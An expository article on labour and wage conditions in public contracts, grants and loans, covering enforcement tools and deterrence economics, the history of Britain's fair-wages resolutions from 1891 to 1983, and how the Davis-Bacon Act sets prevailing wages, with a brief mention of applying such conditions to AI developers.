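# Labour and wage conditions on public spending: enforcement, evasion and the extension to AI safety

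## How a government attaches conditions to the money it spends

A spending condition is a duty that a firm or other body accepts in return for a public contract, grant, loan, lease or tax credit. Governments have used such conditions for well over a century, at first mainly to protect wages, as in the fair-wages clause that Britain adopted for its contractors in 1891. McCrudden (2004), in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, called the practice "linkage" and described its popularity in nineteenth-century Europe and North America as a way to address labour standards and unemployment. Governments could use the same device to make companies that develop artificial intelligence with public money follow safety practices, such as testing, containment, security or incident reporting. Whether this would work depends a good deal on how such conditions operate and on what a firm loses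 by ignoring them.

### Regulation and terms of payment

A spending condition applies only to those who take the government's money, whereas an ordinary law binds everyone in its field. A minimum wage act, for example, applies to every employer in the country, including the many who have never sold anything to the state. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, distinguished the two by the source of the duty, since the authorities set a regulation unilaterally while a contractual duty rests on agreement.

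That difference limits what a condition can do. A firm that would earn $200,000 on a contract and spend $300,000 meeting its terms will not bid, and its conduct elsewhere will not change. But the government can stop paying a firm that breaks the terms and refuse to deal with it again, sanctions that a regulator often lacks.

The ways of attaching conditions differ mostly in when the money moves and who holds it at the time. Under a contract, the state is a customer and usually pays in stages, so it can withhold money if the firm breaks the terms. A grant supports the recipient's own project, often at a university or non-profit body, and its conditions bind the recipient for the life of the award. With a tax credit, the firm builds first and claims the credit afterwards from a tax authority that may know little about building sites. A lender can check compliance before it releases each part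 of a loan, but once the borrower has all the money, the lender's main threat is to demand early repayment. Under a lease of public land, the tenant pays the state, and the condition can last for decades because the state still owns the land.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, records that its American member states, meeting in Havana in 1939, urged that credit agreements between their countries provide for fair labour standards on all the work the agreements financed. During the Second World War the United States put a labour clause into its contracts for strategic materials from abroad. The clause required sellers to obey their own country's labour laws and to supply shelter, water and safety appliances even where those laws did not require them.

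### Reasons for conditions, and objections

The usual economic argument for wage conditions is that governments tend to award work to the lowest bidder, and where labour is a large part of the cost, the easiest way to bid lowest is to pay workers less. A committee of experts that surveyed the subject for the ILO in 2008 described the remedy as taking labour costs out of the competition. If every bidder must pay at least the local standard, they have to compete on something else. This works only if the condition binds every bidder. Where some firms evade it, a wage clause makes matters worse for honest firms, which price their bids at the required wage and lose to rivals that do not.

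A second reason is moral, or at least reputational. The same committee wrote that governments should act as model employers and should not be seen to employ people, through contractors, on terms below a certain level of protection. This argument would hold even if low-wage bidding had no effect on wages in the wider market. It also extends more easily to other subjects, since a state may want to avoid funding a dangerous laboratory practice for much the same reason it wants to avoid funding sweated labour.

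Critics object first that a government requiring higher wages may pay more for the same road, with taxpayers bearing the difference. The ILO committee conceded that its position ran against the prevailing view of procurement, which puts unrestricted competition and "value for money" first. Corvaglia treats labour clauses as among the most significant examples of the tension between liberalised markets and other policy aims. How much more the road costs is an empirical question that the low bid alone cannot settle, because part of that bid's apparent efficiency may come from paying workers less.

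The other objection is that the rule has nothing to do with the purchase. Paying builders the union rate does not make a bridge stronger. The answer behind the American wartime clause was that people working in decent conditions produce more and lose fewer hours to stoppages and accidents, so the buyer gets more of what it is paying for. That answer works only where better conditions actually improve performance. The model-employer argument does not depend on performance, so those who rely on it have to accept that they are using the purchase to pursue a separate aim.

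### The five parts of a design

Anyone who writes a spending condition has to decide what the standard is, whom it covers, how to monitor compliance, what happens after a breach, and who can complain. The ILO's *Convention (No. 94) concerning labour clauses in public contracts* (1949) gives one set of answers in the form of a treaty.

| Part | What Convention No. 94 provides |
|---|---|
| Standard | Wages, hours and other conditions no less favourable than those that collective agreements, arbitration awards or national laws set for the same work in the district |
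| Coverage | Contracts of central authorities for public works, goods and services, including the work of subcontractors; states may exempt small contracts and managerial, technical, professional or scientific staff |
| Observation | Notices at the workplace, records of hours and wages, and a system of inspection |
| Sanction | Withholding of contracts "or otherwise"; withholding of payments so that workers can obtain their wages |
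| Complaint | No right of complaint for workers or anyone else |

An inspector can check this standard with a payroll and a wage schedule, but many desirable standards are harder to check. Stigler observed that promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" are difficult or impossible to enforce, so parties either leave them out of contracts or enforce them only against flagrant breaches. A promise to develop a technology responsibly is more like these promises than like a wage rate. The buyer may also know too little to write a more precise standard. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract*, warns that where there are no clear standards or industry practices, a public buyer's consultations with suppliers may do little to close its information gap while exposing it to capture, meaning terms that suit the suppliers.

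It also matters who checks for breaches. Stigler argues that an agency needs incentives to enforce a rule efficiently, as well as a mandate. A purchasing office that is accountable for price and delivery has few such incentives. It may even gain from a breach, because a contractor who underpays its workers can pass some of the saving on in a lower bid.

Of the 60 states that had ratified the Convention by the 2008 survey, only about a quarter were substantially implementing it. Several of the others said their general labour law already covered work on public contracts, so no special clause was necessary. This misses the treaty's purpose, because a statutory minimum can be well below what local collective agreements provide. The committee mainly blamed a lack of interest, reinforced by modern procurement policy. It also listed ways in which work had moved beyond the Convention's reach, including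 subcontracting, production abroad, and concessions and public-private partnerships that the Convention does not cover.

### The enforcement tools

A flow-down clause obliges a contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors. Without one, a contractor could comply by employing nobody and subcontracting all the work. The clause matters more when the chain of subcontractors is longer. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, a report to the American agency that enforces federal wage law, found that when large companies shift employment to smaller firms in fierce competition, those firms have stronger incentives to break the rules. He concluded that enforcers should act on the companies at the top of the chain to change behaviour at the bottom. A flow-down clause gives enforcers a legal basis for doing this, but a weak one unless the main contractor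 is also liable for what its subcontractors do.

Self-certification is the recipient's own signed statement that it complies, which nobody else checks before the government pays. It costs the state almost nothing, but by itself it is almost no evidence of compliance. It is useful because a signatory whose statement proves false can be liable for deceiving the government, which is often more serious than the original breach. The more expensive alternative is third-party assessment, in which an approved body independent of the recipient checks compliance.

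Withholding means keeping back contract payments until the contractor corrects a breach. Its great advantage is that the government already has the money, whereas a worker who wins a judgment against an employer still has to collect it. Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, cites a 2013 British government study in which 44% of people awarded unpaid wages by employment tribunals received nothing, and only 32% received the full sum without taking further steps. Withholding no longer works once the government has made the final payment, so a breach discovered after that needs another remedy.

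Debarment excludes a firm from public contracts or grants for a fixed period. It may force a builder that depends on public works to close but have little effect on a company with mostly private customers. The threat is less credible where the government has few other suppliers, because debarring the firm would also harm the government.

Finally, a whistleblower suit lets a private person help the state with enforcement. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who knows that a firm has falsely claimed public money can sue on the government's behalf. The firm may have to pay triple damages, and the person who sued receives a share. This gives insiders a reason to come forward, which many otherwise lack. Stansbury cites an estimate of one complaint to the US Department of Labor for every 130 overtime violations, and a survey in which 43% of low-wage workers who had complained about a problem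 at work reported retaliation.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a contractor gains $250,000 by underpaying 50 workers by $5 an hour for 1,000 hours each. If the chance of detection is 10% and the only sanction is paying the back wages (the difference between what it owed and what it paid), the expected cost of cheating is $25,000, so the firm is $225,000 better off on average. To remove the incentive, the total sanction, including back wages, must reach ten times the gain, or $2.5 million.

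Lost profit from debarment can make up the difference. If the firm repays the $250,000 and then loses $2.25 million in future profit, the total is the same $2.5 million. At a profit margin of 5%, that would take $45 million of lost contracts.

The reasoning goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. On his account a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Ashenfelter and Smith (1977), in *Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, which became a journal article in 1979, applied the idea to wages and treated the penalty as a fixed sum. The version that fits back wages comes from Chang and Ehrlich (1985), in *On the Economics of Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, who corrected errors in that article and in a reply to it. Let M be the required wage, w the market wage that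 the firm would otherwise pay, λ the probability of detection, and k the sanction as a multiple of the underpayment. A firm that cheats then faces an expected hourly labour cost of

w + λk(M − w).

Cheating is profitable as long as this expected cost is less than M, which means λk is less than 1. With a required wage of $25 and a market wage of $20, a 10% risk of having to repay the difference brings the expected cost to $20.50 an hour. At k = 10 the expected cost reaches $25 and the firm is indifferent; a higher k deters it. Back wages alone, where k is 1, can therefore never make cheating cost more than complying, however many inspectors the government hires, because even a firm certain to be caught would pay only the required wage. Chang and Ehrlich also showed that, for a given required wage, the incentive to cheat grows as the market wage falls and as the firm employs more labour, and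 they recommended concentrating inspections where that incentive is strongest.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is a single period and that the firm maximises expected profit, calculates correctly and is indifferent to risk. Attitude to risk matters because, as Becker showed, offenders who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and those who enjoy risk do the reverse. The basic formula also leaves out the loss of contracts and public goodwill, which Chang and Ehrlich add as a separate cost that varies from firm to firm. It also assumes that the firm can pay, but a penalty of $2.5 million does little to deter a company with $100,000 in the bank and an owner who is ready to close it.

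Research has partly established how far real penalties fall short, at least for the general minimum wage. Stansbury collected 160,992 federal cases of underpaid minimum wages or overtime from 2005 onwards and used the more recent ones to calculate how much violators owe, when caught, per dollar of underpayment.

| Type of case in the United States | Cost per dollar underpaid | Chance of detection needed to deter |
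|---|---|---|
| Average first-time violator, federal investigation | $1.205 | 83% |
| Average repeat violator, federal investigation | $1.93 | 52% |
| Average wilful repeat violator, federal investigation | $2.56 | 39% |
| Average violator in a court case, with legal costs | $4.00 | 25% |

Stansbury compared these thresholds with an estimate for fast food, where a violating restaurant had roughly a 1.4% chance of detection through a targeted inspection in a given year, or 4.2% over the three years for which workers can claim. At 4.2%, the contractor in the example would need to face a sanction of about 24 times its gain, or $6 million, to be deterred. Detection may well be more likely on a public contract, where the firm has to file pay records, so the figure indicates only an order of magnitude.

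Lott and Roberts (1995), in *The Expected Penalty for Committing a Crime*, reached the opposite conclusion: actual penalties exceeded the underpayment, and expected costs were high enough to make compliance rational. The disagreement is probably about private lawsuits, which cost the employer far more than a federal investigation but whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Lott and Roberts also started from the observation that most employers comply even where cheating seems more profitable, which is hard to explain with the simple model. Some firms clearly obey the law without weighing the profit. But Stansbury points to studies of American states in which higher penalties reduced violations, so at least some employers do weigh the penalties. Those employers are the main concern in competitive bidding because, as she told MIT Sloan, companies that want to comply may be outcompeted by those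 that do not.

Becker's analysis tends to support very large penalties and fewer inspectors when offenders are neutral or averse to risk, because fines cost society little and detection costs a lot. But he noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is so large. Stigler added that harsh penalties for small offences can fail to deter larger ones. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Likewise, a contractor that faces debarment for any breach has little reason to stop after a small one.

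## Britain's fair-wages clauses, 1891 to 1983

From 1891, British government contracts carried a fair-wages clause based on a resolution of the House of Commons, which expresses the House's opinion but lacks the force of a statute. The House replaced the 1891 resolution in 1909 and again in 1946, largely because contractors had found ways round the existing wording. It withdrew the last version with effect from September 1983.

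### The case for a clause

Sydney Buxton, Liberal MP for an East London constituency, moved the first resolution on 13 February 1891. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he argued that government work drew many bidders because the state always paid, paid quickly and was a good client to advertise. This competition, he said, favoured builders who did not intend to pay the usual wage, and the others could either stop bidding or underpay their men too. Buxton added that underpaid men did poor work, so the state saved on a building and then spent heavily on repairs.

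Other members gave examples. Charles Fenwick, who seconded the motion, described a contractor who had done painting work at Portsmouth, where painters earned about 6d (six old pence) an hour, and then won a contract to paint the barracks at Woolwich, where they earned 8d. The contractor kept paying the Portsmouth rate, and Fenwick said that Woolwich employers naturally asked why they should pay more than a government contractor did. William Cremer told the House that one of the two firms working at Buckingham Palace paid the 9d an hour that the union considered fair, while the other paid its carpenters and bricklayers 7d or 7½d.

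Government contracts already banned sub-letting (passing part of the work to a subcontractor), but Buxton said the ban carried no penalty and departments allowed sub-letting almost as a matter of course. A middleman who took over part of a job had to make a profit, probably by using cheaper materials or paying lower wages. The motion therefore proposed that contractors be required, "under penalty", to keep to the recognised wages and hours of the trade and not to sub-let without specific permission.

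Buxton expected trade unions to do much of the checking. For two years the London County Council and the London School Board had made contractors sign a declaration about the wages they paid. He called the workmen and their unions "a sort of watch-dogs" who were always ready to report a breach. He thought firms would keep their word, since a firm that lost the right to tender would lose more than it could gain by cheating. The scheme needed no inspectors, but Buxton also complained in his speech that union men could hardly ever take work on government contracts because the pay was too low. If that was true, the unions had few if any members to report breaches on the sites where underpayment was worst.

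Norris, the member for neighbouring Limehouse, asked what the penalties would be, who would judge whether a contractor had complied, and who would define the recognised customs of a trade. He wanted to drop the penalty and the ban on sub-letting, and instead bar any contractor who broke the conditions from government work for three years, as American debarment later did. His proposal would have settled the sanction, but someone would still have had to decide whether a contractor had broken the conditions.

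David Plunket, the minister responsible for public buildings, objected that no firm could build a warship without a dozen or more subcontractors. He had a different remedy for repairs to public buildings in London, where an earlier pricing system had cut the bill from about £130,000 to about £90,000 but brought frequent complaints about wages. Under the next contract, the government would reimburse the contractor's wage bill in full, so the contractor would gain nothing by paying less. This suited only work in which the state could separate wages from the rest of the price.

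The House unanimously accepted a milder text drafted by Plunket. It declared that the government had a duty to guard against "sweating" (very low pay in bad conditions), which a House of Lords committee had recently exposed, and to prevent the abuses of sub-letting. The government was also to make "every effort" to secure "such wages as are generally accepted as current in each trade for competent workmen". The text had no rule on hours and dropped the words "under penalty".

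### Enforcement by correspondence

Two years later a member asked the Speaker whether the resolution bound the new Parliament and government. According to Hansard for 21 March 1893, the Speaker replied that breaking it carried no penalties and that the question was one for the House. That night the same member tried to have the House reaffirm the resolution. Hansard's report of the exchange shows that Buxton, by then a junior minister, thought this unnecessary and admitted that departments had found the resolution difficult to apply. The debate ran out of time at midnight.

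A department that ignored the resolution therefore risked only criticism in Parliament, and a contractor had to meet only the terms written into his contract, which varied between departments. The War Office's minister explained in Hansard in November 1893 that his department did not assume the "current" wage was the union rate and did not usually make contractors display their rates of pay.

The worst quarrel came in 1896, over whether contractors had to pay the wages of their own district. The Admiralty's contracts had required wages "current in the district" where the contractor did the work, a phrase that the resolution itself did not contain. George Goschen, the minister in charge, removed it from large shipbuilding and engineering contracts. He defended the change in the debate of 24 March 1896, recorded in Hansard, saying that London wages were about 15% higher than elsewhere and that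 London firms argued they should receive better prices if they had to pay them. Buxton, who had opened the debate, had already argued that no trade had a single national wage, so the resolution would be practically a dead letter without the reference to the district. The case of the Woolwich painters illustrates his point, because 6d an hour was a current wage in Portsmouth.

Unions also pressed Goschen to remove three London engine-builders from his list for paying below the standard rate. He refused because London would have lost productive capacity that the navy needed. When he asked a union deputation who set the standard rate, one member answered, "The trade union." Buxton had always described the rate as one that employers and workmen negotiated. That definition worked where they had reached an agreement, but it was little help in a dispute with large firms that paid their own rates.

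Fenwick's account of the Victoria Barracks in Belfast shows how a contractor could defeat an inspection. Painters there received 6½d an hour when they should have had 7½d. Their union complained in September 1895, and letters went back and forth until December, when the War Office sent a man to supervise the payment of wages. The contractor paid 7½d while he watched, but after he left told the men to hand back the extra money or lose their jobs. One refused and wrote to the inspector, and the contractor paid only after repeated visits to the War Office and a threat of legal action. The War Office minister said he could not accept this version of events without further inquiry. In another of Fenwick's cases, the War Office rejected a complaint about carpenters' pay at Aldershot, but the union's secretary then made a surprise visit and collected the facts himself, and the contractor had to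 refund the money.

Four-fifths of the complaints that reached the Admiralty came from trade organisations, and only one came from men working on the contract. Goschen took this as a sign of outside interference. Events in Belfast suggest another explanation, that workers could lose their jobs for complaining, whereas union officials could not. Delay also helped contractors, because a short contract could end before the department finished its inquiries.

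The government agreed to a select committee, which reported in 1897. According to the Board of Trade's *Labour Gazette*, the committee recommended a common form of tender and contract for all departments and a published list of contractors with the nature of their contracts. It also found that the resolution had not harmed employers or workers and had probably promoted agreement between them, according to *Fair Wages on Government Contracts*, a press report in the Feilding Star. This finding countered the fear that a wage condition would damage industry, but it is weaker evidence of compliance, since a clause that departments seldom enforced would also have done employers no harm. The two recommendations would have made a breach easier to notice, but they did not provide for inspectors or penalties.

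### The 1909 resolution

By 1907 contractors could satisfy the clause by keeping two scales of pay. An MP asked about firms that paid up to seven shillings a week below the standard rate but promised the standard rate to men on Post Office work. Buxton, now Postmaster General, confirmed that the clause applied to work under the contract "and to that alone" (Hansard, 1907).

A committee reviewed the clause before the House revised it. According to the press report *Fair Wages Question*, the committee kept the reference to wages current in the district, declined to restrict contracts to firms that paid fair wages throughout, and could not agree on whether to substitute union rates. The House went further on 10 March 1909. Contractors now had to observe hours as well as wages, and the new standard for both was what employers and trade societies "commonly recognised". The Press Association's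 *Government Contracts and Wages* reports that some Conservatives and free-trade Liberals objected that this officially recognised local union rates while the government was still free to buy from low-wage suppliers abroad.

The new wording still did not specify wage rates. When a member asked the War Office to draw up a schedule of fair wages for the potteries and print it in its tender forms, the minister, Richard Haldane, replied that the resolution did not contemplate this (Hansard, 1909). His department was also slow to apply the change. In October another member complained that its tender forms still contained the old clause, and Haldane attributed the delay to the need for departments to act uniformly (Hansard, 1909). A standing committee of officials from eight departments and public bodies (listed in Hansard, 1910) advised on the wording.

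A department enforced the clause mainly through its list of approved firms. The Postmaster General stated in Hansard (1913) that any wilful breach led to a firm's removal from the Post Office list, but that a complaint to the firm was usually enough. He gave no figures for either. Complaints also reached Parliament. A question in Hansard (1909) alleged that a Walthamstow contractor paid cabinetmakers between 6d and 8½d an hour when the union rate was 10½d, and worked them 55 hours a week, five more than usual in London.

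George Isaacs, a printing-union official who became Minister of Labour in 1945, had dealt for years with employers who evaded the clauses, and he described their methods in Hansard (1946). Some paid a shilling or two a week below the rate and counted afternoon tea and sick pay towards the difference. Others paid the proper wage until the government work ended and then cut it. One well-regarded printing firm told him it had to cut wages in part of its machine room because the price of government contracts had fallen so low. Some firms dismissed union members because they knew these workers would report them.

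### The 1946 resolution and the international treaty

The 1946 text dealt with most of these practices. Employers' and union leaders had agreed it with the wartime coalition in 1942. The London County Council had already set a precedent by extending its own clause to all of a contractor's employees, and in Hansard (1937) an MP urged the government to make the same change. The Spectator (1946) described the motion as mostly uncontroversial, except for a two-word amendment that started an argument about compulsory union membership.

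| | 1891 | 1909 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage standard | Wages generally accepted as current in the trade | Rates commonly recognised by employers and trade societies | Rates set by negotiation or arbitration in the district; failing that, the general level among similar employers |
| Hours | No rule | Same test as wages | Same test as wages, along with other conditions of labour |
| Workers covered | Those on the contract | Those on the contract | Everyone in a workplace that the contractor used for the contract |
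| Judge of a dispute | The contracting department | The contracting department | An independent tribunal, if the parties could not settle |

The wider coverage removed the advantage of keeping two pay scales in one workshop. Before a department put a firm on its list of those invited to tender, the firm also had to give an assurance that it had met the conditions for at least the previous three months. This was a weak form of self-certification, because the firm vouched only to the best of its knowledge and belief. Contractors had to display the resolution at the workplace, recognise their workers' freedom to join a union, and answer for their subcontractors. The union rule protected the people enforcement had depended on since Buxton's day.

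By then the principle had spread beyond contracts. Isaacs named Acts on sugar, road traffic, London transport and air navigation as examples of laws that attached fair-wages conditions to grants, loans or subsidies.

Three years later the ILO used the British resolution as a model for Convention No. 94. According to Hansard, Harold Walker, Labour's employment spokesman, told the Commons in 1982 that the crucial words of the treaty's second article came straight from the British text. The two texts set much the same standard, but the Convention also provided for wage records, inspections and the withholding of payments. The 1946 resolution had none of these and was enforced only when somebody complained.

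### From complaint to award

By the early 1980s a complaint went first to the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, a public body that tried to bring the employer and the union to a settlement. If that failed, the Central Arbitration Committee heard the case and could make an award setting the terms the contractor should observe. Norman Tebbit, the Conservative employment secretary, told the House of Commons in December 1982 that these awards were not directly enforceable in law, although the government expected contractors to comply. When a colleague pressed him, he said only that it would be "curious" for the government to keep making contracts with a firm that refused to comply.

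An award of this kind required the contractor to pay only what he should have been paying anyway. The threat of an award, like the threat of back wages in Chang and Ehrlich's model, could not by itself make cheating unprofitable. Any effective deterrent had to come from the fear of losing government business.

### What the number of claims can show

Tebbit asked the House to withdraw the resolution and relied heavily on how rarely anyone had used it. Between 1946 and 1975 there were 65 claims, of which 13 succeeded in whole or in part. Claims then rose to a peak of 570 in 1978. Ten claims succeeded at least in part in 1980, four in 1981 and five in 1982 up to the debate.

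Tebbit blamed the surge in claims on incomes policy, the limits that governments of the 1970s placed on pay rises. A union that could not negotiate an increase above the limit could try to win one through an award by showing that a contractor paid less than the established rate in the trade. More than 95% of all claims came from major unions in engineering, shipbuilding and aerospace. Tebbit's examples included engineers at British Aerospace who earned between £6,000 and £9,000 a year. He concluded that well-organised and fairly well-paid workers were using the low-paid as a "battering ram".

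Tebbit took the low number of cases before 1976 as proof that the clause had protected hardly anyone. His opponents thought it showed that the clause deterred violations. Walker compared the clause to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which nobody would abolish just because few people were prosecuted for breaking it. He said that if departments had applied the clause properly, there would have been no cases at all.

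The count supports neither conclusion. The surge showed that unions knew how to bring claims and brought hundreds of them when there was enough to gain, so the number of claims reflected the reward for claiming at least as much as underpayment. The count also left out disputes that ended after a letter or a meeting, as most did according to the Post Office in 1913. Workers without a union had little means of making a claim, which is probably one reason so few claims came from the worst-paid trades. Tebbit's figures on who used the clause are good evidence that it did little for those workers, but they do not show that contractors paid them properly.

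The labour market matters too. In 1946 Harold Macmillan, supporting the resolution for the Conservatives, said that the clause was not very important for the moment but would become so when the Treasury next forced departments to take the cheapest bids. Employers who are short of workers have to pay the going rate whatever their contracts require, and Britain had low unemployment for most of the period up to 1975. There were 19 successful claims in about three years after the surge, compared with 13 in the thirty years before it. Tebbit presented the later figures as a decline, but they were low only by comparison with the late 1970s. The increase over the period before the surge may reflect worse underpayment during the recession. It may equally reflect habits that unions had acquired under incomes policy, or the repeal in 1980 of Schedule 11 to the Employment Protection Act 1975, which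 had given unions another way to claim under a similar rule for the whole of industry.

Separating the two readings would have required payroll data from contractors whom nobody had accused and from similar firms with no government work. If the clause was irrelevant, both groups would have paid the district rate. If it deterred underpayment, the contractors would have paid the rate and the other firms less. If the contractors also paid less than the rate, the clause was not working and the complaints system was failing to detect the underpayment. Researchers could also use the repeal as a test, by comparing the change in contractors' wages after September 1983 with the change at firms that had never worked for the government, or at firms with council contracts that kept a fair-wages clause. Looking at contractors alone would mislead, because unemployment was high and the public sector was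 contracting out more of its services at the time. Neither Tebbit nor Walker offered evidence of either kind.

### Repeal

Tebbit argued mainly on principle that employers and their own workers should settle pay, and that an outside award could upset a firm's whole pay structure by raising one group above the others. He also claimed that awards had priced low-paid workers out of their jobs. When asked for evidence, he pointed to the number of people who had become unemployed after the wage explosion of recent years, but that figure could not isolate the effect of a few dozen awards.

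Many employers disagreed with him. The National Federation of Building Trades Employers wrote that the resolution helped to support the industry's national agreement on pay and conditions, and that repeal could bring more disputes and higher building costs. The Electrical Contractors' Association expected repeal to lead to more moonlighting, less training, eventually lower safety standards, and more use of the "lump", in which builders took on nominally self-employed men. The government named 38 organisations that had submitted views. Walker reached 22 of them and found only two in favour of the motion. Ministers disputed part of Walker's count, saying that most of those who replied to the British Institute of Management's consultation had recommended repeal.

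John Townend, a Conservative, suggested that large firms often ran these trade associations and feared competition from smaller firms. He may be right, and his suggestion fits the employers' own account quite well. Firms that paid the agreed rate wanted protection from rivals that did not, as Buxton had offered them in 1891. Their opposition to ending the clause is the best evidence in the debate that it had some effect on bidding, at least in construction, but it cannot show how large the effect was or whether the taxpayer got value for it.

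The government also had to leave the ILO treaty, because it could not withdraw the resolution while the Convention still bound it. States could denounce the Convention only during a set period once every ten years. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, Britain did so on 20 September 1982, the first day it could, with effect a year later. Walker protested that the government had acted while Parliament was in recess and before the House had voted. Tebbit answered that the House was still free to keep the resolution. In his opening speech he had played down the treaty, pointing out that only 51 countries had ratified it (the number later reached 60) and that 95 had not, including the United States, West Germany and Japan.

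Walker predicted that repeal would help private firms to undercut public employees in hospital cleaning, laundry and catering. Newer British rules again try to protect outsourced workers in these services. The House approved the motion, and the resolution lapsed on 21 September 1983. From that date the government left the clause out of new contracts and released existing contractors from it.

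## The Davis-Bacon Act: how the required wage is set and what it costs

Under the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, firms on US federal construction contracts above $2,000 must pay at least the prevailing wage, the rate that the Department of Labor finds to be usual for each trade in the area. The United States lists these rates, whereas the British clause told contractors to pay the local rate without listing it. Since 1964 the prevailing wage has included fringe benefits such as health insurance and pensions, or their value in cash. Congress has added the same requirement to more than 70 other statutes that support building work through grants, loans and guarantees. The Department of Labor's *Updating the Davis-Bacon and Related Acts Regulations* (2023) estimates that these laws together cover $217 billion of construction a year and 1.2 million workers.

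### Why Congress passed the Act

Robert Bacon, a Republican congressman from Long Island, first proposed a bill in 1927, after an Alabama contractor won the job of building a veterans' hospital in his district and brought a crew from the South to do it at Southern wages. According to *Davis-Bacon Act* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, contractors were hiring workers from lower-wage areas and underbidding firms that paid local rates. This was Buxton's complaint of 1891, except that the cheap labour now came from another region. The Depression made it more urgent, because federal projects were among the few sources of building work. Supporters relied largely on cases like the Long Island hospital, which prove that the practice existed but give little idea of how common it was.

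The Act does not mention race, but the workers in Bacon's case were black, and historians still dispute how much that mattered. In the House debate of 1931, Clayton Allgood of Alabama complained about a contractor who transported "cheap colored labor" to compete with white workers. The legal scholar David Bernstein has argued that the Act was meant to keep black workers off federal sites, and that it rewarded building unions that excluded them. Defenders reply that Bacon told a committee in 1927 that he would object just as much to Mexican workers, or to non-union workers from any other state.

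Allgood's remark is good evidence of his own motive and weaker evidence of the rest of Congress's motives. But the law could have excluded black workers whatever its sponsors intended. If unions and employers discriminate, a black worker may be able to get a job only by accepting less pay, and a fixed rate removes that option.

### A rate that bidders know in advance

The 1931 Act required contractors to pay the prevailing wage but did not require anyone to say beforehand what it was. Representative William Kopp acknowledged that some might find the term vague, but said the Secretary of Labor would have the power to settle it. In practice, the Secretary ruled only when a dispute arose after the government had awarded the contract.

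This left much of the original problem in place. Suppose one builder prices carpenters at $1 an hour and another wins the job by pricing them at 60 cents, each claiming to have used the local rate. If the Secretary then decides that the rate is $1, the winner has to absorb the difference or find a way to avoid paying it, and the honest bidder has already lost the job. Congress amended the Act in 1935 to make agencies state the minimum rates when they advertised for bids. Bidders then all priced the same wage, and inspectors could check the payroll against it. Haldane had declined to provide such a schedule in Britain in 1909.

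Congress did not define "prevailing", however. At a hearing in 1932 the Associated General Contractors (AGC) said that unions wanted the union rate to prevail always, while contractors and many congressmen favoured the rate paid to the largest number of workers. The law left the choice to the Department, which has changed its definition twice.

Two later Acts extended wage requirements beyond construction. The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 covered firms that supplied the government with goods. The Department stopped issuing wage rates under it in the 1960s, after a court held that manufacturers challenging a rate could see the confidential survey returns behind it. The federal minimum wage has been the effective floor ever since. The Service Contract Act of 1965 applied locally prevailing rates to services such as cleaning and guarding, and still does.

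### How the Department makes a wage determination

A wage determination is the schedule of prevailing wages that applies to a contract. The Department draws up separate schedules for four types of construction (building, residential, highway and heavy), and usually starts with data from a single county. It asks contractors, unions and trade associations what workers in each job class earned on recent projects. Each form covers one contractor on one project and lists the number of workers in each class and what they were paid. Replying is voluntary, but knowingly sending false data is a crime. In the late 1990s, unions and other third parties supplied about a third of the forms.

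At that time the Department would issue new rates only if at least a quarter of those it had contacted replied, and it needed data on at least three workers from two contractors for each job class. It then calculated a rate for each class, and the 1996 schedule for the Washington area covered 143 crafts. The Department publishes its schedules online, and the agency buying the construction puts the relevant one into the contract. The rates normally stay fixed for that contract even if a newer survey appears. If the schedule has no rate for a job the contractor needs, the parties have to propose one for approval, a procedure called conformance.

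Setting the rates cost little compared with the construction spending they applied to. GAO put the 1997 cost at about $5.5 million and 51 full-time staff, when federal construction exceeded $40 billion a year. The dollar cost was roughly $1 for every $7,000 spent on construction.

### The majority, the average and the 30% rule

The choice of formula can change the required wage by several dollars an hour. Suppose a survey finds ten electricians, of whom four earn $40, three earn $30, and one each earns $25, $26 and $28. No rate covers a majority. If the Department then uses the average, the required wage is $329 divided by ten, or $32.90, which none of the ten earns. If it instead uses the most common rate whenever at least 30% of workers earn it, the required wage is $40.

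The Department used the second method from 1935. In 1982 it published a rule that dropped the 30% step, so that the required wage was the average unless a single rate covered more than half the workers. Litigation delayed the change until April 1983. The 2023 rule restored the 30% step for surveys completed on or after 23 October of that year.

The argument for dropping the 30% rule had been that it ignores the other 70% of workers, pushes up costs and gives too much weight to union agreements. The last point has some merit, because two wages count as the same only if they match to the penny, which union rates do by design and individually agreed wages seldom do. In the example, six of the ten electricians earn less than $40, but they are split among four different rates. Opponents of the 2023 rule pointed out that union rates prevailed in 42% of determinations in 2022, although unions represented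 less than 20% of construction workers. The Department of Labor answered that this comparison merely assumes a different meaning of "prevailing".

The Department's own main argument was that averages were no longer a last resort. They had produced perhaps 15% of rates before the 1982 rule and about 26% soon after it, but accounted for 63% in a sample of 19 recent surveys. The Department expected the 30% step to cut this share to 31%. It also argued that an average allows one low-paying contractor to lower the required wage, and cited the 2001 rate for electricians in Eddy County, New Mexico. That average included the pay of cheaper workers whom a Texas firm had brought in for a single job, which is close to the problem the Act was meant to solve.

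The 30% rule does not fully solve the problem either. The table shows the ten electricians from the example plus an outside crew earning $20 an hour.

| Electricians in the survey | Required wage, majority or average | Required wage with the 30% step |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | $32.90 | $40.00 |
| With three outsiders at $20 | $29.92 | $40.00 |
| With four outsiders at $20 | $29.21 | $29.21 |
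| With five outsiders at $20 | $28.60 | $20.00 |

Under the 30% rule, a crew just below the threshold has no effect on the required wage, but a slightly larger one sets it by itself. An average changes more gradually as the crew grows. The 30% rule therefore protects better than an average against a few unusual wages, but worse against one big employer. This weakness matters in thinly populated counties, where a single project may account for much of the survey.

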